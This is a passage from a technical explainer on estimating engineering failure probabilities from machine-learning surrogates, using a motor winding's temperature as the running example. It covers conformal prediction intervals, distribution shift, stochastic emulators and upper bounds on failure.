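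The noise estimates for the magnet differ by a factor of 18, although all five methods used recordings from the same sensor. Nobody knows the sensor's true noise. Gupta expects the magnet to have the noisiest readings because the rotor spins, and only the Gaussian process gives a higher noise estimate for the magnet than for the other parts. But its estimate of 1.62 °C is high for such a sensor, and Gupta suggests that it includes motor behaviour that the kernel could not represent. If so, this is another noise estimate that includes model error.

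### Using the intervals under new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or calibrated a model and those in which they use it. Suppose the winding's records contain only the two cooler duty states, both with noise of 5 °C, and production now requires the heaviest load. The network extrapolates a mean of 146 °C with the same noise of 5 °C. The 95% upper bound is 154.2 °C, just below the limit of 155 °C. The true mean is 150 °C and the true noise is 8 °C, so the winding exceeds the bound in 30% of hours and the limit in 27%.

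Training could not have prevented this, because the loss is a sum over recorded hours and doesn't constrain the variance output at loads without any. At those loads, the output depends only on how the fitted formula extrapolates. The physical causes of scatter may also change. A variation in airflow that moves the temperature by 4 °C at moderate load moves it further when the winding has more heat to lose. Chen and colleagues' ensemble also underestimated the noise outside its training data. Conformal calibration doesn't help, because q measures how well the learned noise matched the errors at the old loads.

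Lawal and colleagues tested how much coverage such changes cost, with twelve methods on seven public engineering data sets. They tuned every method on data from the original conditions only, as an engineer would have to, and aimed for 95% coverage in three settings. Without shift, the test data were a random part of the original data. Under soft shift, they leaned towards one end of a physical variable but overlapped with the training data. Under hard shift, five of the data sets required predictions outside the training range:

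- the strength of concrete more than 28 days old
- the heating load of buildings with more glazing
- a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours
- a yacht hull's resistance at higher speeds
- the wear of a ship's gas-turbine compressor at top speeds

The other two changed the relation between inputs and outcome. One was the remaining life of turbofans with a new kind of fault, and the other a cheap air-quality sensor entering its first winter. The table gives average results for eight of the methods, with widths as a share of the outcome's range:

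| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, noise only | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
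| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |

Conformalised quantile regression scores each outcome by how far it falls outside a predicted quantile band. Without shift, the conformal methods covered about 95% or more of outcomes on every data set. Under hard shift, no method that always gave a finite interval averaged more than 75% coverage. Coverage averaged 46% on the five data sets outside the training range and 81% on the other two. Coverage tended to fall more when a method's prediction error grew more (rank correlation 0.74).

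The boosted trees, which model noise but not their own possible error, had the narrowest intervals and the lowest coverage under hard shift. Trees also predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. Two other tree-based methods predicted a heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre for buildings with 40% glazing, the same as for 25% glazing. The actual average for buildings with 40% glazing was 25.4. The intervals from all tree-based methods covered 2–4% of outcomes for these buildings, with or without conformal calibration.

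Deep ensembles did better because their members tend to disagree more where they are wrong. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between their interval width and their error was 0.65, but the intervals were much too narrow.

A Gaussian process with the usual kind of kernel widens its intervals as the inputs move away from the data. The conformal version divides errors by the predicted standard deviation, as in the four steps above, and its coverage in the worst group stayed at 90% under soft shift. Under hard shift, its intervals averaged two-thirds of the outcome's range, and its coverage varied from 100% for concrete to 32% for the yacht. The kernel determines how fast the intervals widen, and the original data can't show which kernel is right for the new conditions. With one kernel, the Gaussian process covered every outcome for the ship's compressor, but the intervals were twice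 as wide as the outcome's range. Across all the tuned methods, improvements on validation data from the original conditions were almost uncorrelated with improvements under hard shift (a rank correlation of 0.04).

Weighted conformal calibration came closest to meeting its coverage guarantee. It gives more weight to calibration points whose inputs resemble the new ones, and returns an infinite interval when too few of them do. Under soft shift, its finite intervals covered 95% of outcomes. Under hard shift, it returned infinite intervals for 85% of points on average, and for 98% of those outside the training range. An infinite interval is the right response when the calibration data contain no information about the new conditions, but the finite intervals were not always reliable. For concrete, 3% of points received finite intervals, which covered only 67% of outcomes. The weights depend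 only on the inputs, so the method can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

Such a change can persist unnoticed. The prediction intervals from the air-quality sensor's Gaussian process contained the measured value in at least 93% of held-out hours before December, but in only 69% to 74% in each month from December to March. Yet at most 1.6% of the winter readings of any one input fell outside that input's earlier range.

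Seven data sets are too few to rank the methods, and Lawal and colleagues found no detectable difference between the methods' Winkler scores under hard shift. They also didn't test a two-output network with scaled conformal calibration. But no calibration on the original data alone can guarantee coverage outside that data's range, so the missing information has to come from physical laws or new measurements. Ten test hours at the heaviest load would give the winding's mean temperature with a standard error of 2.5 °C. That would probably reveal a prediction 10 °C too low, but could easily miss the 4 °C error in the example.

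## From a predicted distribution to a failure probability

A prediction interval starts from a probability, such as 95%, and gives a range of temperatures. A failure calculation starts from a temperature, the operating limit, and gives the probability of exceeding it. For an outcome Y in duty state x, this is the conditional failure probability,

s(x) = P(Y > limit | x)

From here on, s(x) means this probability, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise. If the predicted distribution is normal with mean m(x), then s(x) = 1 − Φ((limit − m(x)) / σ(x)), the formula already used for the winding.

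### Averaging over duty states

Let I equal 1 in an hour when the winding exceeds its limit and 0 in any other hour. The average of I over all hours is the failure probability, and its average within one duty state is s(x). Averaging within each state first, and then over the states in proportion to the time spent in each, gives the same result as averaging over all hours at once. Therefore

failure probability = E[I] = E[s(X)]

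where X is the duty state in a randomly chosen hour. With a few separate states, this expectation is a weighted sum. With continuous inputs such as load and speed, it is an integral over their distribution. For the winding,

0.90 × 10⁻¹² + 0.09 × 0.00135 + 0.01 × 0.266 = 0.0028

or about one hour in 360. The heaviest state contributes 0.00266, which is 96% of the total. When a network supplies the means and the noise, the same sum gives the plug-in failure probability.

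The calculation has to include the noise because, at the heaviest load, the winding can exceed 155 °C in one hour and stay below it in the next. A network that predicted only the mean would give 150 °C for both hours. All three means are below the limit, so the calculated failure probability would be zero.

Averaging probabilities rather than temperatures also matters. Over all hours, the winding's peak temperature has a mean of 122.1 °C and a standard deviation of 8.1 °C. A single normal curve with those values gives a 0.026 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the limit, about a hundredth of the correct figure. The estimate is too low because the true distribution is a mixture of three curves, and the single curve barely reflects the small, hot one.

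### The time spent in each state

If the motor ran at its heaviest load for 2% of the hours instead of 1%, the failure probability would nearly double, to 0.0054, with no change in the motor or the network. The distribution of duty states therefore matters as much as the network, and an engineer may know that distribution less well. Even if the hours are independent, a log of 1,000 hours contains an average of 10 hours at the heaviest load, with a standard deviation of about 3. Real loads come in runs, which makes the share of hours at the heaviest load harder to estimate.

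The wind industry relies on this separation between a machine's response and its duty. Lee, Byon and colleagues (2013) explain in *Bayesian Spline Method for Assessing Extreme Loads on Wind Turbines* that manufacturers test a few turbines at their own site to learn how the distribution of the largest load in ten minutes depends on the wind. For each new wind farm, engineers then average that conditional distribution over the local wind conditions. Without this separation, almost every new farm would need its own turbine test. The design load for a 50-year life is the load that the turbine exceeds with a probability of 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ in each ten-minute interval, or on average once in 50 years (2.6 million intervals).

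A motor supplier could do the same. In a plant that runs the motor at its heaviest load 5% of the time, with the middle state unchanged, the failure probability would be 0.013. But s(x) applies at a new site only if the unrecorded conditions are similar there. The 5 °C of noise in the middle state includes the variation in airflow at the original plant, and airflow may vary more in a dustier one.

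Engineers usually estimate the conditional load distribution by sorting the records into wind-speed bins, for example 2 metres per second wide, and fitting a separate curve in each. Lee and colleagues object that some bins contain few or no records. They instead fit one generalised extreme value distribution, a family of curves for maxima, and let its position and width vary smoothly with the wind.

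The winding's hourly peak is also a maximum, so a curve from this family, such as the Gumbel, may fit it better than a normal curve. Switching to Gumbel curves with the same means and standard deviations raises the middle state's conditional failure probability from 1.35 to 12 in 1,000. The overall failure probability rises only from 0.0028 to 0.0034, because most of it comes from a state whose mean is close to the limit, and the shape of the far tail has little effect there.

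### Counting failures or averaging probabilities

With continuous inputs, engineers usually estimate E[s(X)] by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many duty states at random from their distribution. They can use the draws in two ways:

- **Counting.** For each duty state, draw the noise as well and record whether the simulated temperature exceeds the limit. The estimate is the share of draws that do.
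- **Averaging.** For each duty state, compute s(x). The estimate is the average of these values.

Both are right on average, but Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability analysis of non-deterministic models using stochastic emulators*, prove that averaging is more precise for the same number of draws. They use the law of total variance:

Var(I) = E[s(X)(1 − s(X))] + Var(s(X))

The first term is the variance of failing or surviving within a duty state, and the second is the variance of s(x) between duty states. With N draws, the counting estimate has variance Var(I)/N and the averaging estimate has variance Var(s(X))/N. The first term can't be negative, so the averaging estimate never has a higher variance than the counting estimate.

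For the winding, Var(I) is 0.00277, of which 0.00207 is within states and 0.00070 is between them. Averaging therefore needs a quarter as many draws as counting for the same standard error. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.53 in 1,000 for counting and 0.26 in 1,000 for averaging. The true failure probability is 2.78 in 1,000.

According to a rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ by counting failures takes about 10ʳ⁺² draws for an error of 10%. That many draws produce about 100 failures, and this count typically varies by 10. The winding would need about 36,000 draws by counting and 9,000 by averaging.

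The size of the gain depends on the noise. In a deterministic simulation, s(x) is always 0 or 1, so the first term vanishes and the two methods are identical. For the winding, the error that remains after averaging comes almost entirely from drawing the heaviest state too often or too rarely.

Averaging also requires a cheap way to compute s(x). A two-output network provides one, since each value takes a single evaluation of Φ. A detailed simulation or a test bench reports only whether one particular run failed, so the engineer would have to repeat every duty state M times to estimate its s(x). Pires and colleagues show that the variance for N duty states is then

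[Var(I) + (M − 1) Var(s(X))] / (NM)

For the winding, running 1,000 duty states ten times each estimates the failure probability with a standard error of 0.95 in 1,000. This is almost twice the standard error from counting failures in 10,000 separate duty states. When the number of runs is limited, it's better to use each one for a new duty state.

These standard errors measure only the error from random sampling. If the network's noise estimate is wrong, the estimated failure probability is still wrong after a million draws, even though its standard error is small.

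### Emulating a random simulation

Pires and colleagues applied the averaging method to stochastic simulators, programs that give a different result each time they run with the same inputs. A wind-turbine simulation is one example, because it generates new gusts for each run even at the same average wind speed. They replaced the simulator with two kinds of stochastic emulator, surrogates that predict the whole distribution of its result.

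The first, a generalised lambda model, describes the distribution in each duty state by its quantiles:

Q(u) = λ₁ + (1/λ₂) [ (u^λ₃ − 1)/λ₃ − ((1 − u)^λ₄ − 1)/λ₄ ]

Q(u) is the value below which a share u of outcomes falls. λ₁ sets the position of the distribution, λ₂ its width, and the other two parameters its tails. Each parameter is a polynomial in the inputs, except λ₂, which is the exponential of a polynomial so that it stays positive. s(x) is 1 − u for the u at which Q(u) equals the limit, found by numerical search. The model can represent skewed noise but not noise with two peaks.

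The second, a stochastic polynomial chaos expansion, adds an artificial random input Z to the polynomial:

Y ≈ polynomial(x, Z) + ε

where ε is a small normal error. For a given x, Pires and colleagues evaluate the polynomial at 100 values of Z. This gives a weighted mixture of 100 normal curves, so s(x) follows as it does for a mixture density network, and the noise can have two peaks. Neither emulator needs repeated runs at the same inputs for its training.

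The first test extended the textbook problem of a structure that fails when its load exceeds its resistance. The resistance had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the load a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Two hidden random factors, with standard deviations of 2.8% and 9.6%, changed the resistance and the load in each run. The exact failure probability is 0.003154. (The paper's formula lacks a minus sign, but the value is right.) Fixing both hidden factors at 1 would give 0.0023, about a quarter too low.

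The second test concerned a beam that fails when it sags by more than 20 millimetres, which is 1/250 of its span. The inputs were the load and the beam's dimensions. The beam's stiffness varied randomly by 15% and was not an input. The exact failure probability is 0.001019. It would be about 0.00015 if the stiffness were fixed at its average, so most of the failures depend on the variation in stiffness.

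For each test, Pires and colleagues trained the emulators on between 500 and 50,000 simulator runs, with 50 separate training sets of each size, and averaged s(x) over a million random inputs. They compared the results with estimates made by counting failures among the same number of simulator runs. With 1,000 runs or fewer, the emulators were fairly accurate, and their slight bias shrank as the training sets grew. Many of the counts were zero, which made the estimated failure probability zero as well. For the beam, 500 runs contain no failures about 60% of the time.

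The average can be accurate even if s(x) is wrong in places. In the first test, the maps of s(x) differed noticeably from the exact map with 500 runs, slightly with 5,000, and not visibly with 50,000.

The third test used 96 years of simulated operation of a 5-megawatt reference turbine. The emulators predicted the largest bending moment at the root of a blade in ten minutes from average wind speed alone. Pires and colleagues trained them on 500, 15,000 and 50,000 of these simulations and estimated the probability that the moment would exceed each possible limit. With 500 simulations, both emulators followed the average moment well except in strong winds, where they had few examples. Their exceedance probability curves approached the curve from the full data as the training sets grew.

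In this test, the generalised lambda model gave steadier estimates than counting, but the polynomial chaos expansion gave less steady ones. The expansion fitted badly near 25 metres per second, the speed at which the turbine shuts down, and predicted much larger moments there than the simulator had produced. This result is consistent with the total-variance proof, which covers only the error from random sampling. That error is tiny with a million draws, so nearly all the variation between repeated estimates comes from the training sets. The emulators usually give steadier estimates than counting because they fit a smooth distribution to all the runs, including those that survived, but they lose this advantage when the fit is wrong.

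Both emulators are polynomials, but the formula E[s(X)] applies to any model that outputs a distribution for each duty state, including the networks that estimate a mean and a variance.

### Choosing where to simulate

Most runs in a training set that covers the inputs evenly are in duty states that hardly affect the failure probability. Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2026), in *AL-SPCE*, first posted in 2025, use active learning, in which the emulator's current state determines the next runs. They choose the duty states with the highest value of

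p(x) × Var[ŝ(x)]

where p(x) is the probability density of the duty state and ŝ(x) is the emulator's estimate of s(x). The rule favours states that are both common and poorly known. To get the variance, they draw 100 plausible sets of polynomial coefficients, using a standard large-sample approximation for their errors, and compute ŝ(x) with each. The method adds five runs at a time and then refits the emulator.

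They compared it with the same emulator trained on a fixed, spread-out set of runs, and with counting. The test problems were the resistance and load problem, the turbine with a fixed limit, and a simulated epidemic among 2,000 people in which "failure" means too many new infections. The table gives the median estimate per 1,000 from 15 repetitions, with the relative standard deviation in brackets.

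| Test | Reference value | Simulator runs | Active learning | Fixed training set | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance and load | 3.15 | 1,000 | 3.23 (4%) | 3.02 (26%) | 3.0 (61%) |
| Epidemic | 0.75 | 2,000 | 0.69 (5%) | 1.46 (27%) | 0.5 (75%) |
| Wind turbine | 2.03 | 1,000 | 1.80 (39%) | 5.13 (46%) | 2.0 (65%) |

On the first test, counting would need about 230,000 runs to become as steady as active learning with 1,000. On the turbine, it would need only about 3,300. With 250 runs on the turbine, the median was 1.60 and the relative standard deviation was 76%, so a single estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Pires and colleagues nevertheless describe the turbine results as accurate with as few as 250 runs.

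The epidemic result is more worrying for safety work because the repetitions agreed within about 5%, but their median was 8% too low. An engineer who ran the method several times could mistake the agreement for accuracy. Pires and colleagues suggest that the search concentrates on the failure regions it finds early and misses other, small ones. They also have no reliable rule for when to stop, because the estimate keeps fluctuating as runs are added.

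Active learning requires control over the next duty state, which is possible with a simulator or a test bench but not with the log of a motor in service. For the turbine, the method selected its runs from about 5 million existing simulations.

### Networks that produce random outcomes

Zheng and others used a neural network for the same purpose in a 2022 conference paper. According to Pires and colleagues, they trained it by quantile regression and then drew both the inputs and the quantile level τ at random. If τ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the predicted τ-quantile is a random draw from the predicted distribution, so this is the counting method. One could also use averaging, by finding the τ at which the predicted quantile equals the limit for each input and averaging 1 − τ over the inputs. Pires and colleagues object that the approach needs repeated runs at the same inputs, but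 the pinball loss by itself does not require them.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Informed Deep Monte Carlo Quantile Regression method*, reconstructed the temperatures of electronic components in satellites from a few sensors. Their network takes the sensor readings and a random quantile level as inputs, and its loss combines the pinball loss at the sensors with a penalty for violating the heat equation. The noise comes from sensor drift, and Zheng and colleagues use it to compute lower and upper probabilities that each component stays within its working range, instead of including it in a single probability. This is sensible because sensor error doesn't change the component's temperature.

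*Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026) describes a more general network that takes one or more random numbers as extra inputs, much as the polynomial chaos expansion takes Z. Running it repeatedly in one duty state gives a sample of possible outcomes, and the share above the limit estimates s(x). *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) also averages a conditional failure probability over the inputs, but its predicted spread represents the surrogate's own error rather than noise.

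The choice of inputs determines what s(x) means. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026) uses the two polynomial emulators to predict a distribution for each candidate design. If the inputs describe only the design and everything else counts as noise, s(x) is the failure probability of that design and needs no further averaging.

### A map for concrete mixes

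Qu, Song and Wang (2026), in *Reliability-based mix design for concrete compressive strength*, computed such a map for concrete recipes. Failure here means a strength below 40 megapascals (MPa) after 28 days. Their surrogate adds a small neural network to a physical formula for strength, and they fitted it to a public set of 1,030 tests. They estimated its uncertainty by changing three things at random and measuring how much the predictions varied:

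- Dropout in the network changed them by 0.83 MPa.
- Changes of about 5% in the constants of the physical formula changed them by 1.57 MPa.
- Small errors added to the inputs changed them by 0.22 MPa.

Qu and colleagues call the third part aleatoric and report that it makes up 8.6% of the uncertainty. They set the size of the input errors themselves, at 0.02 standard deviations for the network and 0.01 in the original units for the physical formula, rather than learning the aleatoric part from the data. For water, 0.02 standard deviations is about 0.4 kilograms per cubic metre, or 0.25% of the average content. Larger errors would have given a larger aleatoric part. The reported percentages are also shares of a sum of standard deviations, although standard deviations do not add. As a share of the variance from the three sources, the aleatoric part is 1.5%.

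The three sources together have a standard deviation of about 1.8 MPa, while the reported total is 4.99 MPa. The difference comes from a calibration factor that widens the intervals to cover 95% of the strengths in a separate part of the data. About 87% of the final variance is therefore not attributed to any source. Much of it could be real variation between batches of the same recipe, so the finding that noise is small has little support. Qu and colleagues leave an explicit noise model to future work.

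The map leaves out the input errors. Its standard deviation comes from dropout and the changed constants, multiplied by the calibration factor, and ranges from about 3 MPa for familiar recipes to 8 MPa at the edges of the data. The factor makes the overall size of the standard deviation realistic, but differences between recipes still reflect model disagreement, which need not match the variation between batches. For a familiar recipe with a mean strength of 42.5 MPa, the map would give a 20% chance of falling short. If batches of that recipe really varied by 4.5 MPa, the chance would be 29%.

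Qu and colleagues use the map to recommend 0.33 to 0.36 kilograms of water per kilogram of binder (cement, slag and fly ash) and 340 to 360 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, for at least an 80% chance of reaching 40 MPa. They checked a wider range of recipes against the data and found that 44 of 45 mixtures had reached 40 MPa. But the 12 mixtures with the recommended water ratio and at least 300 kilograms of cement averaged 57 MPa, well above the 43 to 47 MPa at which the map gives an 80% chance. Most mixtures that strong would reach 40 MPa even if the map were wrong near the 80% boundary. Testing repeated batches of one recipe at that boundary would be a stricter check, and the scatter in their strengths would also provide the missing noise estimate.

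## Turning a prediction interval into an upper bound on failure

A plug-in failure probability depends on the far tail of the predicted distribution, where engineers have the least data to check it. An upper prediction bound (here, the "prediction bound") is one temperature for each duty state. It needs less data to check, because an engineer can count how often the winding exceeds it in held-out hours. Conformal calibration guarantees this miss rate on average, whatever the shape of the noise. Together with the time spent in each duty state, the miss rate gives an upper bound on the failure probability (the "failure bound").

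### The inequality

Let Y be the winding's peak temperature in an hour, X the duty state, U(X) the prediction bound for that state and α the probability that Y exceeds U(X). Call an hour flagged if U(X) is above the limit. Now take an hour in which the winding exceeds its limit without having been flagged. Y is above the limit and U(X) is not, so Y is also above U(X), and the prediction bound has missed. Every failure is therefore either flagged or a miss. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

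failure probability ≤ P(U(X) > limit) + α

The proof doesn't require normal noise or an accurate network. A poor network needs a wider margin to reach the same miss rate, so it flags more hours. That makes the failure bound larger but not false. The inequality does have five premises:

- **The miss rate holds in service.** When the winding moved to a load missing from its records, its 95% prediction bound stayed just below the limit. The inequality would give 0 + 0.05, but the winding exceeded the limit in 27% of hours.
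- **The mix of duty states is right.** If the heaviest load fills 2% of the hours instead of 1%, twice as many of its hours are flagged.
- **Y is the temperature itself.** If the engineer calibrates with a thermocouple that reads 3 °C low, α applies to the readings, and the actual temperature exceeds the prediction bound more often.
- **α covers every miss at the top.** A two-sided 90% conformal interval guarantees only that at most 10% of outcomes fall outside it. They could all lie above it, so the engineer has to add 0.10 and not 0.05.
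- **α applies to the calibration data in hand.** The conformal guarantee is only an average over calibration sets, so the true miss rate for one particular set can be higher.

*Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this average with a stricter guarantee that the coverage from a given calibration set reaches its target with high probability. The inequality then holds for that set with the same confidence.

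Lützow and colleagues' method also covers several outputs at once. It puts uncertain quantities inside a trained network and uses a linear program to choose their sizes, so that the prediction sets cover the calibration data and are as small as possible. Each prediction set is a zonotope, a symmetrical shape with flat sides. They don't compute failure probabilities, but the inequality still holds if "flagged" means that the zonotope overlaps the failure region. For a part that fails when either its temperature or its stress is too high, a joint 95% region adds 0.05 to the failure bound, while two separate 95% bounds add 0.10 because each can miss on its own.

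### The winding at different miss rates

Suppose the network has learned the winding's means and noise exactly, so that its prediction bounds are the true quantiles. At α = 0.05, these bounds are 128.2, 148.2 and 163.2 °C for the three duty states. Only the bound for the hottest state, which accounts for 1% of the hours, is above 155 °C. The failure bound is therefore 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, about 20 times the true failure probability of 0.0028.

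Most of the 0.06 is α, so a smaller α should help, and at first it does:

| α | Prediction bound, middle state | Prediction bound, hottest state | Flagged hours | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 142.6 °C | 154.2 °C | none | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 148.2 °C | 163.2 °C | 1% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 151.6 °C | 168.6 °C | 1% | 0.02 |
| 0.0014 | 154.9 °C | 173.9 °C | 1% | 0.0114 |
| 0.001 | 155.5 °C | 174.7 °C | 10% | 0.101 |

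Between the last two rows, the prediction bound for the middle state crosses the limit. This flags another 9% of the hours and makes the failure bound nine times as large.

If the quantiles are exact, U(x) is above the limit if and only if the conditional failure probability s(x) is above α. The failure bound is therefore P(s(X) > α) + α. This bound counts every hour when U(x) is above the limit as a failure, although only 27% of hours fail even in the hottest state. No choice of α brings the bound below 0.01135, which is four times the true failure probability.

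Letting the miss rate vary between duty states would remove this loss. The inequality still holds with the average miss rate over the states in place of α. If the engineer sets U(x) at the limit everywhere, no hour is flagged, and the average miss rate equals the failure probability, 0.0028. But the engineer would need to know the true miss rate in each state, and conformal calibration guarantees only the average.

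### Choosing α after seeing the data

An engineer who has settled on α = 0.001 and got a failure bound of 0.101 will want to try α = 0.0014. This is harmless if the quantiles are exact, because the inequality holds for every α. But if the prediction bounds are estimated from data, some will be too low by chance, and choosing the α that gives the smallest failure bound tends to select them. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that the coverage guarantee is lost if α depends on the data. Its remedy is a confidence band for the whole distribution of calibration scores, which covers every α at once.

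The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a simple band of this kind. With n independent calibration hours and 95% confidence, the true miss rate at every threshold is at most the observed rate plus √(ln 20 / (2n)). For 1,000 hours the addition is 0.039, which raises the winding's failure bound from 0.0114 to 0.05. For 100,000 hours the addition is 0.0039 and the bound is 0.015. Choosing α with the training data and calibrating on other hours avoids the addition, because the original guarantee still holds.

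Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, also choose confidence levels after seeing the data, searching for those that give the lowest bound. They bound the error rate of a classifier that decides by whether a score is above zero, and assume that the scores of each class follow a normal distribution. They compute the error rate with pessimistic values for the mean and standard deviation, then add the probability that these values are not pessimistic enough. This bound has the same form as the inequality above, a tail probability plus a miss rate.

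Because of the search, the total isn't a guaranteed bound. Günther and Liggesmeyer call it an estimate because they also replace an expected value with the observed one. In their simulations with normal scores, it fell below the true error rate in only about six cases per million. The margin above the true rate is wide because the formula counts every case of insufficient pessimism as an error. For 100 hours in the winding's middle state, with a sample mean of 140 °C and a sample standard deviation of 5 °C, the lowest total is about 0.019, and the true value is 0.00135.

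Whether the scores are normally distributed matters more than the search. On breast cancer data, the scores of the benign samples were not normally distributed. The plug-in formula gave an error rate of 3.0% for these samples, but the classifier got 4.5% of them wrong. The upper bound of 7.5% was still above the observed rate, but Günther and Liggesmeyer don't consider it reliable.

### A battery below its temperature limit

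In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, Chin (2026) applies conformal calibration to networks that predict a whole temperature field and suggests using the intervals for battery safety. According to Chin, if the upper end of a 90% interval lies below a safety limit such as 60 °C, the probability that the true temperature exceeds that limit is below 10%.

That would be right if the interval had 90% coverage in every individual case. Average coverage guarantees less. A case passes the check if its prediction bound is at or below the limit. If a passing case then exceeds the limit, it has also exceeded its prediction bound, and at most a share α of all cases do that. Dividing by the share of cases that pass gives

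P(Y > limit | pass) ≤ α / P(pass)

With α = 10%, the guaranteed upper bound on failure is 10% if every case passes and 20% if half of them do. If a tenth or fewer pass, there is no guarantee.

The loss can be large in practice, because designs are more likely to pass when the network underestimates their temperature. Suppose that a network screens battery designs against a limit of 60 °C, and that its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Adding 2.56 °C to each prediction gives a bound that 10% of the true temperatures exceed. One design in ten runs at 50 °C, and the rest run at 61 °C. Nearly all the cool designs pass. A hot design passes only if the network underestimates its temperature by more than 3.56 °C, as happens for 3.7% of them. In total, 13.4% of the designs pass, and a quarter of those are too hot, compared with the formula's upper bound of 75%.

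*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same warning for any group a user selects for follow-up, and describes a correction that calibrates only on data that would also have been selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops this correction for many selection rules, including those based on a preliminary prediction set, as in the battery check.

In the example, calibrating on designs that pass raises the margin from 2.6 to 4.4 °C. If the engineer then rejects every design whose new prediction bound is above 60 °C, only 3% of the remaining designs are too hot. The guaranteed upper bound on this share is 13% instead of 10%, because the second rejection selects among the designs again.

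Another problem with Chin's intervals is that their coverage applies to single pixels. Each field has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so 90% coverage allows about 102 pixels per field to fall outside their intervals. The hottest pixel could be among them in every field. Chin lists the lack of joint coverage as a limitation but considers pixel coverage sufficient for engineering because safety factors already allow for variation across a part. The battery claim, however, is about the maximum temperature.

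Dividing α by the number of pixels would give joint coverage, but a finite interval would then require at least 10,239 calibration fields, and Chin had 200. It is easier to calibrate the maximum directly, since that is the quantity that matters. The engineer can score each calibration field by its true maximum minus its predicted maximum, and 200 fields are plenty for a 90% bound on that difference.

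The measured coverage of 89.1% comes from simulated heat conduction in a chip. Chin describes a battery model with five scenarios, such as fast charging, but gives no coverage results for it.

### Bounds from the mean and variance alone

A two-output network supplies a mean and a variance without any calibrated quantile. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, turns these into a failure bound for noise of any shape. For an outcome Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

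P(Y ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

The proof uses the fact that, for any positive number t, (Y − μ + t)² is at least (kσ + t)² whenever Y − μ is at least kσ. The expected value of (Y − μ + t)² is σ² + t², and the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given positive level is at most its expected value divided by that level. The probability that Y − μ is at least kσ is therefore at most (σ² + t²) / (kσ + t)². This bound is smallest at t = σ/k, where it equals 1 / (1 + k²).

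When the limit is three standard deviations above the mean, the bound is 0.1, and one can't improve it without knowing more about the noise. A winding that peaks at its 155 °C limit in one hour out of ten and at 138.3 °C in the others has a mean peak of 140 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, so it reaches the limit as often as the bound allows.

Noise with a single peak can't behave like that. For such noise the bound falls to 4 / (9(1 + k²)) when k is at least 1.29, and to 4 / (3(1 + k²)) − 1/3 for smaller k. At three standard deviations it is 0.044. For the winding's three states, the bounds are:

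| Distance to the limit | Normal noise | Single-peaked noise | Noise of any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 standard deviations | 10⁻¹² | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.00135 | 0.044 | 0.10 |
| 0.625 standard deviations | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Average over the hours | 0.0028 | 0.018 | 0.034 |

The skewed noise of the earlier example, with a 0.018 chance of passing the limit from the middle state, is well within the 0.044.

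More than half of the 0.034 comes from the coolest state, which would contribute almost nothing if the noise were normally distributed. The variance alone can't rule out a rare, extreme hour at light load. If an engineer can show from the heat balance that the winding can't reach 155 °C at that load, the average falls to 0.016.

These figures assume that the predicted mean, m, is exact. Even if it is not, Chebyshev's argument bounds the failure probability by v / (limit − m)², where v is the expected squared residual around m. The bound still holds because v already includes the squared error of the mean, provided that the network has learned v correctly for the given state. In the middle state, the bound is 25/225, or 0.11.

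### Interval predictor models

An interval predictor model, which Campi and colleagues introduced in 2009, fits a band to the data instead of a curve. In the simplest version, the band has a centre line f̂(x) and a constant half-width h, and the fit makes h as small as possible while keeping every training point inside:

minimise h, subject to |yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)| ≤ h for every training point i

The method uses no noise distribution. Its guarantee comes from scenario theory, which treats each data point as a constraint on the solution. Only a few points, called support points, would change the band if removed. If fitting the band is a convex problem with d adjustable parameters, there are at most d support points. Suppose we fit the band to N + 1 independent points. A given point lies outside the band fitted to the other N only if it is a support point, so a new outcome falls outside a band fitted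 to N points with an average probability of at most d/(N + 1).

A stronger result applies to the band in hand. The chance that its violation probability, meaning the probability that a new point falls outside, is greater than ε is at most

β = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from N. For a straight band, d is 3 (slope, height and half-width). With 1,000 points, the average violation probability is at most 0.3%, and with 99.9% confidence the actual one is at most 1.1%. In the failure inequality, ε takes the place of α.

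In *Uncertainty Modelling for Scarce and Imprecise Data in Engineering Applications*, Sadeghi (2020) uses prediction intervals as surrogates for simulations, counts how often the interval's edge crosses the limit, and states that the resulting failure bounds "must be expanded by ε". On a wavy test function with two inputs, the expanded upper bound was always above the true failure probability. But with 1,000 training points, the bound became very loose once the true probability was below 0.01, because ε doesn't shrink as failures become rarer.

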